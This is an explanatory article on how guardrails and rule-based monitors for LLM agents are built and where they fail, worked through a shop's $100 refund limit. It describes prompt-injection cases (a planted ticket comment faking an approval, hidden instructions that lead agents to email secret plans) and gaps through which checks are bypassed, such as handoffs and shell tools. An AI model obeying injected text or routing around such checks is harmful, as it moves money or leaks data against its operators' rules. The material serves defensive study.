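# Runtime guardrails and safety filters in LLM agents: how they are built and how they hold up under change

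## What are guardrails around a model call, and why are they called crosscutting?

A large language model produces text, so it can send an email or move money only through a program that acts on that text. The model and the program together form an agent, in which the model chooses actions in a loop and carries them out through tools. A guardrail is a check in the surrounding program that runs while the agent works. It can allow, block, change or escalate an input to the model, an output from it, or an action the agent is about to take. Software engineers call the requirements behind these checks crosscutting because they apply to many parts of a program and don't belong to any one part. The term comes from aspect-oriented programming, a line of research from the 1990s that dealt with such requirements in ordinary software.

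### The agent loop

The program around the model is called the harness. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (Gertler, Novelli and Floridi, 2026) defines it as the software layer that mediates between the model and its environment. It builds the model's input, runs the tools and keeps the state of the task between model calls. The harness excludes the model's weights and whatever the agent works on, such as a code base or a customer database.

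OpenAI's coding agent Codex follows a typical cycle, described in InfoQ (2026). The harness combines the user's message and other context into one structured object and sends it to the model. The model returns a stream of events. Some are reasoning, typically steps in a plan, and others are tool calls, which are structured requests to run a named function with particular arguments. The harness runs the function, appends the request and the result to the input, and calls the model again. The cycle ends when the model returns a message for the user. According to OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, an agent may make hundreds of tool calls before then, and the input grows with each one.

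Two features of this cycle matter for guardrails. First, the model acts on the outside world only by writing requests, and the harness can decline a request before executing it. Second, every tool result becomes part of the next input, so a web page or a customer's comment reaches the model through the same channel as the developer's instructions.

### A refund limit in the prompt

Suppose an online shop has a customer-service agent that can look up orders, write replies and call a tool named `issue_refund`, which takes an order number and an amount. The shop's one firm rule is that the agent may not refund more than $100 without a manager's approval.

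A customer writes that her $240 coffee machine arrived broken and she wants a refund. The harness sends her message to the model, which returns a request for the order record. The harness fetches the record and calls the model again, and this time the model returns a request to run `issue_refund` with the amount 240. If the harness runs every request without checking it, the money leaves the shop's account before any person has seen the conversation.

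The easiest place for the rule is the system prompt, the standing instructions that the harness includes in the input. A capable model will follow the rule most of the time, but the harness runs the same way whether or not it does. The rule is only one part of the input, along with the customer's complaint and any tool results, and all of it can influence the model's output. Gertler and colleagues therefore class standing instructions as context visible to the model rather than as an enforced permission rule, and argue that a mandatory check needs a control outside the model's discretion.

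The model can get this weighing wrong without disobeying its instructions. *An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon* (2026) includes a support ticket with a planted comment in which the customer says a staff member promised him a full refund and a discount. A model that accepts such a comment as true can pay out $240 while trying to follow the shop's rule, because it treats the approval as real.

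*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence of how often models break rules in their prompts. It presents FORGE, a program that checks an agent's actions against formal rules before the actions run. In one experiment, an agent based on GPT-4.1-mini had to summarise a document containing hidden instructions to email secret merger plans to an outsider. The agent sent the plans in all five trials when it had only a prompt against leaking data, and in none with FORGE in place, under any of three configurations. Five trials with one small and now old model are weak evidence about rates. A larger experiment tested Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview on simulated airline and retail customer service, with the written policy in the prompt throughout. FORGE still blocked at least one action in 33 of 150 pairings of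 an airline task with a model, and in 72 of 342 retail pairings, over four attempts each. Some of these blocks may have been FORGE's own mistakes, because Palumbo and colleagues had to translate the written policy into formal rules. But on those same pairings, task success was higher with FORGE than without it, by 31 percentage points for airline tasks and 8 points for retail tasks, so many of the blocked actions were probably real errors.

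### Policy, monitor, guardrail

A policy is the set of rules for what the agent may do or say, written in ordinary or formal language. The refund rule is a policy in ordinary language, and it leaves open whether the limit applies to each refund or to each order, and whether store credit counts. If the limit applies to each refund, the agent can return the $240 in three payments of $80. A programmer who turns the rule into code has to settle such points in advance instead of leaving them to a manager's common sense.

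A monitor observes a run and judges it, and it is a guardrail only if it can also intervene. A script that reads the payment log every night and lists refunds above $100 is only a monitor, while a function that holds a tool call until it has reached a verdict is a guardrail. Usage in the literature is looser. For example, Palumbo and colleagues call FORGE a runtime monitor, although it is also a guardrail because it blocks actions.

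A guardrail can intervene without ending the conversation. In an example from *LedgerAgent* (2026), a customer returning goods wants $989.70 refunded to his Mastercard, but the order's payment history shows he paid with a gift card. A gate checks the proposed refund against that history and returns it to the model for revision. The model explains the constraint, the customer complains but accepts a refund to the gift card, and the gate allows the second request. For the coffee machine, the natural intervention is to escalate by holding the refund, sending the request to a manager, and telling the model it has done so.

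A check on tool calls doesn't cover the agent's replies, which can also break the refund rule. One task in *An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon* lets the agent offer a small goodwill credit but requires approval from Finance for anything larger. The customer demands far more than the limit, and no approval exists. The agent fails if it promises the refund or claims to have passed the request to Finance, and neither failure involves a payment. A shop that wants to prevent empty promises needs a second guardrail that checks outgoing replies.

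Guardrails differ from two other defences. One is training the model to refuse certain requests, which changes what it is likely to ask for. Training suits rules that hold everywhere, but not the shop's $100 limit, because the company that trained the model doesn't know about the limit and the shop may change it next month. An external check needs no retraining. *AgentTrust* (2026) presents its checker for tool calls as a complement to training, used to catch mistakes the trained model still makes.

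The other defence is sandboxing, which restricts the files, network addresses and processes that the agent's code can reach. A sandbox could block access to the payment service, but that would also stop the $40 refunds. If it allows access, a $240 refund goes to the same address as a $40 one, so the sandbox cannot block only the larger one. Gertler and colleagues describe this as a permission failure inside an intact sandbox. They note that the reverse can also happen, because an approval rule cannot contain a process that has already escaped its technical boundary.

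### One rule in many handlers

So the rule belongs in the harness. The obvious place for it is the tool handler, the function that runs when the model requests `issue_refund`. A few lines at the top of the handler compare the amount with 100, look for an approval and return an error if there is none.

This works until the shop adds tools. One cancels an order and returns the payment, another grants store credit, and a third corrects a subscription invoice. All of them give money back, so each handler needs a copy of the same lines. The developer who writes a fifth handler next spring has to know that the rule exists. If she forgets it, the handler still runs and its tests pass, but the agent can now give back money without a limit. The copies also become inconsistent over time, so a refund of exactly $100 passes in one handler and needs a manager's approval in another.

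In software engineering, a crosscutting concern is a requirement, such as authorisation or logging, that applies in many modules and doesn't fit within any single one. Scattering means that one concern is spread over many modules, like the refund limit in its four copies. Tangling means that one module mixes several concerns. A refund handler that contains payment logic, the limit, a log entry and a retry rule is tangled, and anyone who wants to change one of these has to read past the code for the others.

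Yu (2026), in *From Goals to Aspects, Revisited*, measured scattering in ZeroClaw, an open-source agent framework written in Rust. Security and authorisation code appeared in 104 of its 200 source files and in 23 of its 29 modules. The framework has a module for human approval, the concern behind the refund rule, but that module held only one of the 17 files that refer to approval. Six of the others were tool handlers. Yu found these files by searching for terms such as "deny" and "auth", which also catches files that only mention a concern, and a single framework may not be typical. Yu's comparison of the code itself is stronger evidence. ZeroClaw limits the rate of requests through three separate implementations with different error formats. It also has three differently built checks to keep the agent's file access inside its workspace, so a developer who fixes a flaw in one may leave the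 same flaw in the other two.

### Aspects

In *Aspect-Oriented Programming*, the standard analysis of the problem, Kiczales, Lamping and colleagues (1997) argued that ordinary programming languages offer one main way to build a system, which is to have one procedure call another. That works for any property that fits cleanly inside a procedure or an object, which they called a component. They used the term "aspect" for a property that does not fit. Two properties crosscut each other when a programmer must compose them in different ways and still coordinate them.

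Their main example was part of a program for recognising printed characters. A clean version, with each image filter as its own procedure, took 768 lines but used memory badly. The efficient version merged the loops of neighbouring filters by hand and took 35,213 lines, and even a small change meant untangling the code and tangling it up again. Kiczales and colleagues then wrote the filters and the memory strategy as separate programs, 1,039 lines in all, and combined them with a third program, which they called an aspect weaver. They called the elements of the main program where the weaver brings the two together join points. Another of their examples, failure handling, is closer to guardrails. To add it to a simple prototype, a programmer has to make small changes throughout the system.

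The rest of the vocabulary belongs to AspectJ, an extension of the Java language that Kiczales, Hilsdale and colleagues, in *An Overview of AspectJ*, present. Its terms have these meanings:

- A *join point* is a well-defined point in the execution of a program, for example the moment at which an object receives a method call.
- A *pointcut* is an expression that selects a set of join points and can pick up values there, such as the arguments of the call.
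- *Advice* is the code that runs at the selected points: before the original operation, after it, or around it. Around advice can withhold the original operation, which goes ahead only if the advice calls `proceed`.
- An *aspect*, in AspectJ, is no longer the troublesome property but the module that deals with it. It holds the advice and the pointcuts that state where the advice applies.
- *Weaving* is the step that connects advice to the join points its pointcut selects, either when the program is compiled or while it runs.

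In pseudocode, an aspect for the refund rule could look like this:

```
aspect RefundLimit {

    pointcut refunds(call):
        every tool call where call.name == "issue_refund"

    around refunds(call) {
        if call.amount <= 100:
            return proceed(call)
        if approvals.contains(call.order, call.amount):
            return proceed(call)
        notify_manager(call)
        return "On hold: refunds over $100 need a manager's approval."
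    }
}
```

The join points are the moments when the harness is about to run a tool, and the pointcut selects those where the tool is `issue_refund`. This is around advice, so a $240 refund happens only if the code reaches `proceed`; otherwise the model receives the message in the last line instead of a receipt. The `approvals` list has to come from a system that managers log in to. If the advice checked the conversation for approval, the customer's planted comment would fool it as it fools the model. The refund handler contains nothing about limits. The aspect applies the limit to each payment separately, so three $80 refunds would still pass. To close that gap, the developer would add a running total for each order, changing only the aspect.

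Builders of agent software have adopted the idea, in some cases by name. *Agent Middleware*, in the documentation for Microsoft's Agent Framework, recommends using middleware to intercept an agent's runs and function calls for "cross-cutting concerns" such as logging and security validation. Palumbo and colleagues describe the layer that connects FORGE to an agent as an aspect weaver, with advice that suspends a call until a verdict arrives. As a demonstration, Yu replaced about 195 lines of scattered rate-limiting code for eight ZeroClaw functions with one shared aspect and a one-line annotation on each function.

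Putting a check in one module does not guarantee that it covers every relevant action or stays correct when the policy or the software around it changes. A developer still has to write each of those annotations, and a ninth function without one has no rate limit. Similarly, the refund aspect covers every call to `issue_refund` but no call to the store-credit tool, and if the agent can also run shell commands, it may reach the payment service without any refund tool. Security engineers use the term complete mediation for the property that every covered action passes the check before it takes effect. If someone later renames the tool to `refund_order`, the pointcut selects nothing, and the harness keeps running without an error. If the shop lowers the limit to $50 and lets Finance approve refunds as well, the aspect keeps enforcing the old rule.

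## Where in an agent can a check be attached, and what does it see there?

The refund aspect attaches at one point in a run, just before the harness executes a tool. An interception point is any place in the harness where a developer can attach a guardrail. A typical run has seven, in this order: the user's input, the input the harness assembles for the model, the model's output, the tool call before it runs, the tool's result, a handoff to another agent, and the final answer. An early check can prevent more because less has happened yet, but it has less information to work with.

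### Before the model runs

A check on the user's input runs before the harness calls the model, so it could prevent everything that follows, including the cost of the model call. In the shop's case, it reads the customer's complaint about her coffee machine, which breaks no rule. Customers may ask for any refund, and whether this one needs a manager depends on what the model later requests. Input checks are better suited to rules about the request itself, such as a rule that the agent should answer only questions about the shop.

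Timing also affects what an input check can prevent. In the Agents SDK, OpenAI's library for building agents, input guardrails run in parallel with the model by default. This saves time, but OpenAI's *Guardrails* warns that the model may already have used tokens or run tools when a guardrail triggers. The guardrail then stops the run with an error, but this does not reverse a refund the agent has already paid. If a developer sets `runInParallel` to `false`, the SDK finishes the check before it calls the model.

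A check can also run at the right time but test for the wrong thing. The sample code in *Guardrails* is meant to block maths homework requests, but its condition is reversed, so it lets them through and halts everything else. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* has a similar example with the condition corrected.

The second point is the input to each model call, which the harness assembles from the system prompt, the conversation, earlier tool results and the list of available tools. A check here can read everything the model is about to read, including a comment planted in a support ticket. It can delete or mark suspicious text, and it can remove tools from the list. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026) examines the source code of eleven agent harnesses, nearly all for coding, and finds both methods in use. Hermes, from Nous Research, scans the instruction files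 it loads from a project and blocks a whole file if it finds a pattern typical of injected instructions. OpenCode, an open-source coding agent, hides a tool from the model if its rules deny that tool outright.

A check on the assembled input can't determine how the model will weigh what it reads. It may also miss text that the harness has left out. Seven of the eleven systems summarise older parts of a conversation as it nears the model's input limit, and the check then reads the summary instead of the original text. *SemaClaw* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) warns that such a summary can silently drop a constraint from early in the session. If the conversation holds the only record of how much the shop has refunded on an order, that record may disappear. The running total for the $80 refunds therefore belongs in a database that the summary can't affect.

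### The model's output

The model's output can contain text for the user, tool calls, or both. The harness hasn't run any of the calls yet, so a check can still stop or change all of them. LangChain, a widely used library for building agents, has a hook that runs after the model responds and before any tool runs. It can be used, for example, to update a tool call's parameters. If the model requests three $80 refunds in one response, a check here can add them up, while a check on each individual tool call has to keep a running total. If the model spreads the refunds over three responses, both checks miss the combined amount unless they keep a total across responses.

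Changing a request is riskier than rejecting it. If a check cuts a $240 payment to $100 to meet a limit, the customer gets the wrong amount, and the model may tell her that she received $240.

Streaming makes the text harder to check. Many chat interfaces show a reply while the model is still producing it, so the user can read the beginning before a check can run on the whole reply. OpenAI's *Examples* has code for a fast version that streams output while the guardrails run and a slow version that validates the whole output before showing it. In the fast version, the customer could read that she is getting $240 back and take a screenshot before the guardrail removes the message. Tool calls don't have this problem as long as the harness waits for the complete request before running anything.

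### Before and after the tool

The refund rule fits best just before the tool runs, when the check has the tool's name and exact arguments and the payment service has not received anything yet. The arguments don't show whether a manager has approved the refund or whether the shop has already paid it, so the check has to look in the shop's own records. The arguments also don't show whether a planted comment led to the request. Checking that requires provenance, a record of which messages, files and tool results may have influenced an action.

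When a person has to decide, the harness must pause the run in a way that lets it resume later. In the Agents SDK, a developer can mark a tool as needing approval. The run then records an interruption instead of executing the tool, and returns a state that the application can store and use to resume the same run once the manager has answered. OpenAI recommends storing the state if the review might take time, but the order can change during a long wait. If a colleague refunds the customer by phone overnight, the manager's approval the next morning triggers a second refund unless the refund handler checks the order again.

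A check can read a tool's output after the tool has run. This is early enough for a tool that only reads data, because the harness can remove a planted comment from a ticket before the comment enters the model's next input. Hermes instead puts markers around untrusted tool results to separate them from instructions, which helps only if the model treats the marked text as data.

A check at this point is too late to stop an `issue_refund` payment, and hiding the result can lead to a second refund. In the Agents SDK, an output guardrail on a tool can replace the tool's result with a rejection message. If it replaces the receipt for a successful $40 refund, the model may respond as if the payment had failed and call `issue_refund` again.

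### Handoffs and the final answer

Suppose the shop divides the work between a front-desk agent, which talks to customers, and a billing agent, which has the refund tools. When the front-desk agent hands over a conversation, a check can read which agent comes next and what the harness passes to it. The check can stop the billing agent from starting, but it runs too early to inspect that agent's requests.

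A handoff from one agent to another can easily bypass checks. In the Agents SDK, input guardrails run only for the first agent in a chain, and output guardrails only for the agent that produces the final output. For example, an input guardrail on a billing agent never runs for conversations handed off from a front-desk agent. The model requests a handoff much as it requests a tool, but the SDK processes the two differently, and OpenAI notes that tool guardrails don't apply to the handoff itself. Approvals are more robust, because a call to a tool that needs approval pauses the run even after a handoff or inside a nested agent.

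Barbaste and colleagues found that coding agents restrict their sub-agents in different ways. Codex passes its sandbox and execution policy on to the sub-agent. Hermes limits the sub-agent to tools that its parent also has. OpenCode passes on the parent's prohibitions but not its permissions. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, a background sub-agent can't ask the user for permission, so the harness refuses any action that requires it. A shop that used this last design would refuse the $240 refund even if a manager was ready to approve it.

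The content of a handoff also limits what later checks can examine. When Codex copies a conversation to a sub-agent, it keeps the user's messages and the agent's final answers but drops the tool calls and reasoning, which keeps the input short. If the shop's harness did the same, and the front-desk agent's final answer said the customer was promised a full refund, a check on the billing agent could examine that claim but not the ticket comment it came from.

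The last point where a check can be attached is the final answer. A check here can stop the agent from promising money that nobody has approved or repeating a card number. It can't undo a payment, and it often can't judge a claim from the text alone. For example, "I have passed your request to a manager" is true only if the harness has created such a request, so the check needs the record of the run as well as the reply. OpenHands, another of the eleven systems, can run this kind of check with a second model, which reads the transcript after each run. The harness then either sends the agent a follow-up prompt or stops.

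### Hooks, middleware and their gaps

Frameworks have different names for the code that developers attach at these points, such as guardrails, hooks, rails and, in LangChain, middleware. LangChain's *Custom middleware* distinguishes hooks that run in sequence at a fixed point from hooks that wrap a model or tool call. A wrapping hook works much like "around" advice in AspectJ. LangChain also supplies ready-made middleware, for example to pause for human approval of tool calls or to detect personal data.

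NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails is a toolkit of programmable checks called rails. It can plug into a LangChain agent through the same middleware. According to NVIDIA, input rails run before every model call and output rails run after every one, including the steps where the model requests tools. OpenAI's input guardrails run only on the initial user input. A separate NVIDIA product, NeMo Flow, manages an application's model and tool calls.

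Claude Code and Codex let users attach hooks to named events. Barbaste and colleagues found that Codex had copied Claude Code's event names almost word for word. Their account of Claude Code is based on a circulating snapshot of its source, so details may differ from the version Anthropic currently ships.

| Framework | Where checks attach | Order and timing | Limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Agents SDK | First input, final output, before and after function tools | Input guardrails run in parallel with the model by default, or before it as an option. Tool guardrails run before and after the tool. | Tool guardrails skip handoffs, hosted tools and the built-in computer, shell and patch tools. |
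| LangChain middleware | Start and end of a run, before and after model calls, around model and tool calls | "Before" hooks run in list order, "wrap" hooks nest, and "after" hooks run in reverse. | Hooks at the start and end of a run fire only once, so they miss the steps between. |
| NVIDIA NeMo Guardrails in LangChain | Before and after every model call | Input rails, model, output rails, tools, then input rails again | The rails attach to model calls and do not wrap the tools. |
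| NVIDIA NeMo Flow | Model and tool calls that it manages | A blocking check, then any rewriting of the request, then execution | The blocking check reads the request as it was before the rewriting. |
| Claude Code and Codex hooks (Barbaste and colleagues) | User prompt, permission request, before and after tools, start and end of sub-agents, before a summary, end of a turn | `PreToolUse` runs before a tool and can block it. `PostToolUse` runs after it. | Background sub-agents in Claude Code cannot ask the user for permission. |

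For the shop, the most serious gap in the table is the exemption for built-in tools in the Agents SDK. If the agent can reach the payment service through the SDK's shell tool, a guardrail on `issue_refund` doesn't run when it does so. The exemptions also change over time. According to Arcjet, a vendor that compares its own security product with OpenAI's guardrails, tool guardrails now also cover some tools from local MCP servers. MCP servers are programs that offer tools to agents through a shared standard, the Model Context Protocol. Tools from hosted MCP servers are still exempt.

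OpenAI advises putting validation next to the tool that creates the side effect in workflows with several agents. This closes the gap at handoffs, but it again scatters the refund limit over several tools. Zhu and colleagues argue that wrappers around individual tools are insufficient when the agent chooses its own path, and that the permission check should be part of the runtime through which every tool call passes. That is better for the shop, provided every call does pass through the runtime, which a later section discusses.

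Execution order can determine whether a check reads the request that the harness will run. Suppose the shop lists two pieces of LangChain middleware, first a refund limit and then a currency converter, and the model requests a refund of 95 euros, or $105. If both wrap the tool call, the limit runs first, reads 95 and lets the request through. If both run after the model call, LangChain reverses the order, so the limit reads the converted 105 and holds the refund. The list looks the same in both cases, so the developer has to know which kind of hook each piece uses.

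NeMo Flow's fixed order has a similar effect, since a later step can rewrite a request after the blocking check has allowed it. NeMo Flow also has "sanitize guardrails". Before execution, these clean the copy of the request that goes to logs and other subscribers. The tool still receives the original, so these guardrails can keep a card number out of a log but not out of an email the agent is sending.

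As documented in late 2025, OpenAI's separate Guardrails package runs its prompt-injection check before and after each tool call, but it runs its checks for personal data and jailbreaks (attempts to make a model ignore its safety rules) only on the agent's input and output. An agent that emails a customer's card number to a stranger halfway through a run would therefore not trigger the personal-data check. When a tool call fails a check, the package by default blocks that call and lets the agent continue and explain the problem. This default suits the refund rule, because halting the run would leave the customer without an answer.

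### One check for fourteen frameworks

Because of the differences in the table, a check written for one framework doesn't work in another without changes. *AEGIS* (Yuan, Su and Zhao, 2026) describes a system that avoids this by modifying the client libraries through which agents call their models. When a model's response contains a tool call, the modified library sends the tool's name and arguments to a separate program, the gateway, and suspends the agent until the gateway returns a decision. The system supports 14 frameworks: nine in Python, four in JavaScript or TypeScript, and one in Go. In Python, a developer imports the library and adds one line, leaving the rest of the agent's code unchanged.

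The gateway first extracts all text from the call's arguments, down to 32 levels of nesting. It then compares the text with 22 patterns for known dangers, such as injected database commands or paths to password files. Finally, it checks the call against the developer's policies, each written in JSON Schema, a standard format for defining valid data. The gateway allows low- and medium-risk calls, blocks policy violations and holds high-risk calls for a person to review.

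The first two stages would have little to check in the refund call. The amount is a number, so the gateway wouldn't extract it as text, and an order number matches no attack pattern. A schema with a maximum of 100 could catch the $240, but the gateway blocks policy violations, so the request might never reach a manager. The schema also describes a single call, so it can't keep a running total.

Yuan and colleagues tested the system on 48 attacks, and it blocked all of them. Eleven were database injections, eleven were prompt injections, and the rest involved shell commands, file paths, sensitive files, deep nesting and data theft. The three nesting attacks tested the extraction stage. The gateway found text buried 9 and 20 levels down, and it flagged text at level 50 as suspicious because it couldn't extract everything.

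A perfect score on 48 chosen attacks is weak evidence about attacks in general. Yuan and colleagues selected the attacks from documented techniques, and the 22 patterns cover many of the same techniques, so the test mostly confirms that the patterns match what they were written to match. Even with a random sample of 48 real attacks, a perfect score would be compatible with a system that misses about 6% of attacks, at the 95% confidence level. The evaluation didn't include an attacker who sees a call blocked and rewrites it, and the data-theft category contained only two attacks. No category covered a permitted tool called with a forbidden amount, so the result isn't evidence about the refund rule. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that the system may miss new variants.

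The test for false alarms used 500 harmless tool calls modelled on production work, and the gateway wrongly flagged six of them, or 1.2%. If false alarms were spread randomly across calls, an agent that makes 100 calls would have about a 70% chance of at least one. But they would cluster, because all six were database queries that used "or" to combine conditions, which resembles a common injection technique. An agent that writes many such queries could trigger false alarms constantly, while the shop's refund tool might never trigger one.

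Over 1,000 calls on a local installation, the check added a median of 8.3 milliseconds, while a typical model call takes one to thirty seconds. A gateway on another network would add its own delay, and a held call can wait up to five minutes for a reviewer.

Yuan and colleagues exclude attacks that bypass the modified library. If the agent runs a script that contacts the payment service directly, the gateway receives only the request to run the script and no information about what the script does.

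### Layers on paper and in source code

Every point has blind spots, so a natural response is to check at several of them. *Swiss Cheese Model for AI Safety* (Shamsujjoha, Lu and colleagues, 2024) gave an early systematic account of this idea, based on 32 studies from a literature search in March 2024. It lists 13 things a guardrail can do, such as block, modify, retry or ask a person, and maps them to the parts of an agent where they might apply. These parts include prompts, goals, plans, reasoning, memory, tools, intermediate results and final results.

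The reference architecture by Shamsujjoha and colleagues puts a layer of guardrails at each of these places. It is named after the Swiss cheese model in risk management, which compares safety measures to slices of cheese. Every slice has holes, but if the holes are in different places, one slice covers the gaps in another. They did not test the architecture in operation, and its benefit depends on the layers having different weaknesses. If the shop checks both the tool call and the final reply, but both checks accept the conversation as proof of approval, one planted comment gets past both. Two layers help more when they rely on different evidence, for example when one of them looks up approvals in the managers' own system.

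Two years later, Barbaste and colleagues found that some production systems have several layers, but do not spread them across the agent in this way. Codex has four: written rules for commands, hooks, a model that reviews actions before they would go to the user, and a sandbox. Claude Code applies fixed rules, then has a model judge the action, then asks the user. Most of these layers act just before a tool runs. This is sensible because it is the last chance to prevent an effect, but a harmful reply that involves no tool call gets past all of them. Other systems have very few checks. Mini-SWE-Agent, a research agent of about 100 lines, limits only steps, cost, time and repeated formatting errors unless the user turns on confirmations. Pi runs its built-in tools without any permission check and, according to its documentation, users could mistake a partial sandbox for a security boundary.

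The source code shows that hooks in Mistral Vibe and extensions in Pi can both rewrite a tool's arguments before the tool runs. The 2024 mapping by Shamsujjoha and colleagues doesn't include modifying a tool call among its actions for tools, though they present the mapping as illustrative rather than complete.

The mapping proposed human review of what an agent remembers before this was done in practice. Google's Gemini CLI now puts lessons it extracts from past sessions into an inbox, where the user reviews them before they take effect. Codex lets a sub-agent update its memory without such a review. Review matters for the refund rule because memory carries text from one run into the next. If the shop's agent stores a note that a certain customer always gets a full refund, the note is part of the model's input the next time he writes, and a check on his new message won't detect it.

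None of the eleven systems runs on a general agent framework such as LangChain, and even Gemini CLI doesn't use Google's Agent Development Kit. The hooks that frameworks document are therefore a poor guide to how these products work, and a guardrail written as LangChain middleware would need rewriting for each of them. Codex has adopted Claude Code's event names, which may make hooks easier to port. Almost all of the systems are coding agents, though, and companies that build customer-service agents may rely on frameworks much more.

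## How do rule-based monitors decide whether a tool call may run?

When the harness holds a tool call, a rule-based monitor decides whether to release it by checking facts about the call and the run against conditions that a developer wrote in advance in a formal language. Designs differ mainly in how much of the run those conditions can refer to. The refund limit requires only the amount and a list of approvals. A rule that the agent must identify a customer before opening her order requires a record of earlier tool calls. A rule against leaking secrets requires information about which documents may have influenced an email.

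### AgentSpec: a trigger, conditions and an action

Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AGENTSPEC*, present a small rule language for agents. Each rule has a trigger, which is the event that activates it, a list of conditions that must all be true, and one or more enforcement actions. Their introductory example guards a bank transfer:

```
rule @inspect_transfer
trigger
    Transfer
check
    !is_to_family_member
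enforce
    user_inspection
end
```

Before the agent transfers money, AgentSpec runs `is_to_family_member`, a Python function that returns true or false. If the recipient is not a family member, AgentSpec pauses the agent and asks the user whether to go ahead. A rule can also stop the run, carry out a predefined action, or make the model re-examine its plan.

The refund rule fits this form, with `issue_refund` as the trigger and the conditions that the amount exceeds $100 and no approval exists. But `user_inspection` would be the wrong response because the user in the shop's chat is the customer, who would approve her own refund. The shop would need a predefined action that sends the request to a manager.

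AgentSpec's rule language has no terms for order or history. But AgentSpec passes the run so far to each condition's Python function, so a programmer can search the earlier steps there. The policy is then in the Python code, and someone who reads only the rule can't tell what it requires.

Wang and colleagues tested AgentSpec on three kinds of agent, the first of which writes and runs code. They gave this agent 750 risky instructions, 30 in each of 25 categories, and it tried to run a program in 422 cases. AgentSpec flagged 333 of these, or 79%. The paper reports over 90%, apparently because it leaves out two categories in which the agent's code did not contain the flaw it had been told to write. Without those categories, the rules flagged 333 of 364 programs. The researchers inspected the flagged programs and judged 58 of them harmless, so about one flag in six was a false alarm. Detection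 varied by category, with the rules flagging all 30 programs with predictable cryptography but only 3 of 25 with side-channel weaknesses, which leak information through signals such as timing.

The second agent, which controls a robot arm, completed up to 79% of the dangerous tasks in a category without rules and none with them. Its success rate on safe tasks fell from 58.6% to 54.3%. A single rule, which lets the robot pour liquid only onto listed objects that may get wet, covered 96 dangerous scenarios. In the third test, a self-driving system obeyed the traffic rules in all eight scenarios. Checking the conditions took one to three milliseconds for the code and robot agents.

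Wang and colleagues wrote their rules from descriptions of the same risks in the tests. The results are therefore good evidence that the language can express such rules and that enforcement works, but weaker evidence of how well the approach handles risks nobody has listed.

### Agent-C: rules about order

*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes Agent-C, a system whose rules can refer to earlier and later tool calls. In one test case from τ-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer service, a customer wants to return a camera and gives an order number. The policy requires the agent to confirm the customer's identity first, but an agent guarded by DynaGuard, a language model trained to judge compliance, opened the order and disclosed its details without doing so. The call broke the policy only because the agent had not yet confirmed the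 customer's identity.

Agent-C's main construct for such cases is `before`. It takes a tool call, a condition under which the rule applies, an earlier call that must exist, and a condition linking the two. In simplified notation, the shop could use it to close the gap that let three $80 refunds through:

```
before(
    issue_refund(order=o, amount=a),
    state(refunded_total(o)) + a > 100,
    f: request_approval(order=p, amount=b),
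    p == o && b == a && output(f) == "approved"
)
```

`state(...)` reads a value from the shop's own database, here the sum already refunded on the order. The first $80 refund brings the total to $80, so the rule doesn't apply. The second would bring it to $160, so Agent-C checks for an earlier approval of that amount on that order. Formally, for every time *t* at which the agent calls `issue_refund` and the second line is true, there must be an earlier time *t′* at which it called `request_approval` and the last line is true.

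Agent-C records each call, its arguments and its result in a list called the trace. To judge a new call, it adds the call to the trace and translates the trace and the rules into logical formulas. It then uses Z3, a program that determines whether a set of formulas can all be true together, to check whether any continuation of the run would satisfy every rule. If the approval is missing, no continuation would, because nothing the agent does later can put an approval before the refund.

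This check happens while the model is still producing its request. Language models generate text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and compute a probability for every possible next token. With an open-weight model, which developers can run themselves, Agent-C can use these probabilities as follows:

1. The model generates the name of a tool.
2. It generates the arguments one at a time. Agent-C discards any argument of the wrong type, such as text where the tool expects a number, and has the model generate it again.
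3. When the call is complete, Agent-C reads the state it needs and runs the check.
4. If the call breaks a rule, Agent-C deletes the tokens back to the tool name and samples again, with a penalty that makes the same call less likely.

Commercial providers don't expose all these probabilities, so with their models Agent-C waits for the complete call, discards it if it breaks a rule, and prompts the model again. If either method runs out of attempts, Agent-C substitutes a harmless call that records an error message, which the model receives in its next input.

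Both methods produced 100% compliance in a comparison on Qwen3-8B, a small open model, so the compliance comes from checking each call before it runs. Deleting tokens during generation cut the model's output by 40% on retail tasks and 54% on airline tasks. It also raised the share of retail tasks completed within the policy from 36.5% to 42.1%.

Kamath and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 115 retail and 50 airline tasks. With the policy only in its prompt, Claude complied in 93% of retail tasks and 70% of airline tasks. With Agent-C, it complied in all of them. The share of tasks it completed within the policy rose from 76.5% to 80.5% in retail and from 42.0% to 43.5% in airline. They also wrote 17 retail tasks in which the customer tries to get something forbidden. Claude carried out the forbidden action in five of these without Agent-C and in none with it. Agent-C's design guarantees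 compliance in any run that ends normally, so the perfect compliance mainly confirms that the software works. The completion figures are more informative, because a strict monitor could easily have made the agent useless.

Kamath and colleagues also encoded the same policies in AgentSpec and tested both systems on three Qwen3 models. With AgentSpec, the agents complied in 65% to 86% of ordinary tasks. The researchers built the competing system, Agent-C, and wrote the AgentSpec rules themselves, so part of the gap may reflect their encoding. On the largest model, AgentSpec completed slightly more airline tasks within the policy than Agent-C, 38.7% against 35.8%. Agent-C increased the average time per ordinary task on that model from 333 to 480 seconds.

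### FORGE: rules about influence

A list of events in time order is enough when one agent does everything, but when several agents work in parallel, an event can come before an action and be unrelated to it. Palumbo and colleagues tested FORGE on a group of five agents that answers questions about drug safety. Each agent session needs a supervisor's approval before it can query a US government database of drug labels. One session's approval can appear in the log before another session's query, but it should not authorise that query. Without FORGE, the agents made 40 unauthorised queries in 15 trials. In the trials with FORGE, it blocked 40 attempts, and the agents then obtained approval and tried again. All 15 final answers were correct both with and without FORGE, and the average trial took 67 seconds with it and 59 without.

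FORGE stores the run as a graph. Each message, tool call and tool result is an event, and arrows lead from it to every later event it may have influenced. The policy is a set of rules in Datalog, a database query language. A Datalog rule has a conclusion on the left and conditions on the right, and a comma between conditions means "and". Evaluating the rules on a finite set of facts always ends and always produces the same result.

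Palumbo and colleagues explain the method with an email. A user asks an agent to summarise a document from an outside vendor, and someone has hidden an instruction in the document to send internal data to an outside address. The run then goes as follows:

- v1: The user asks for the summary.
- v2: The agent requests the vendor document.
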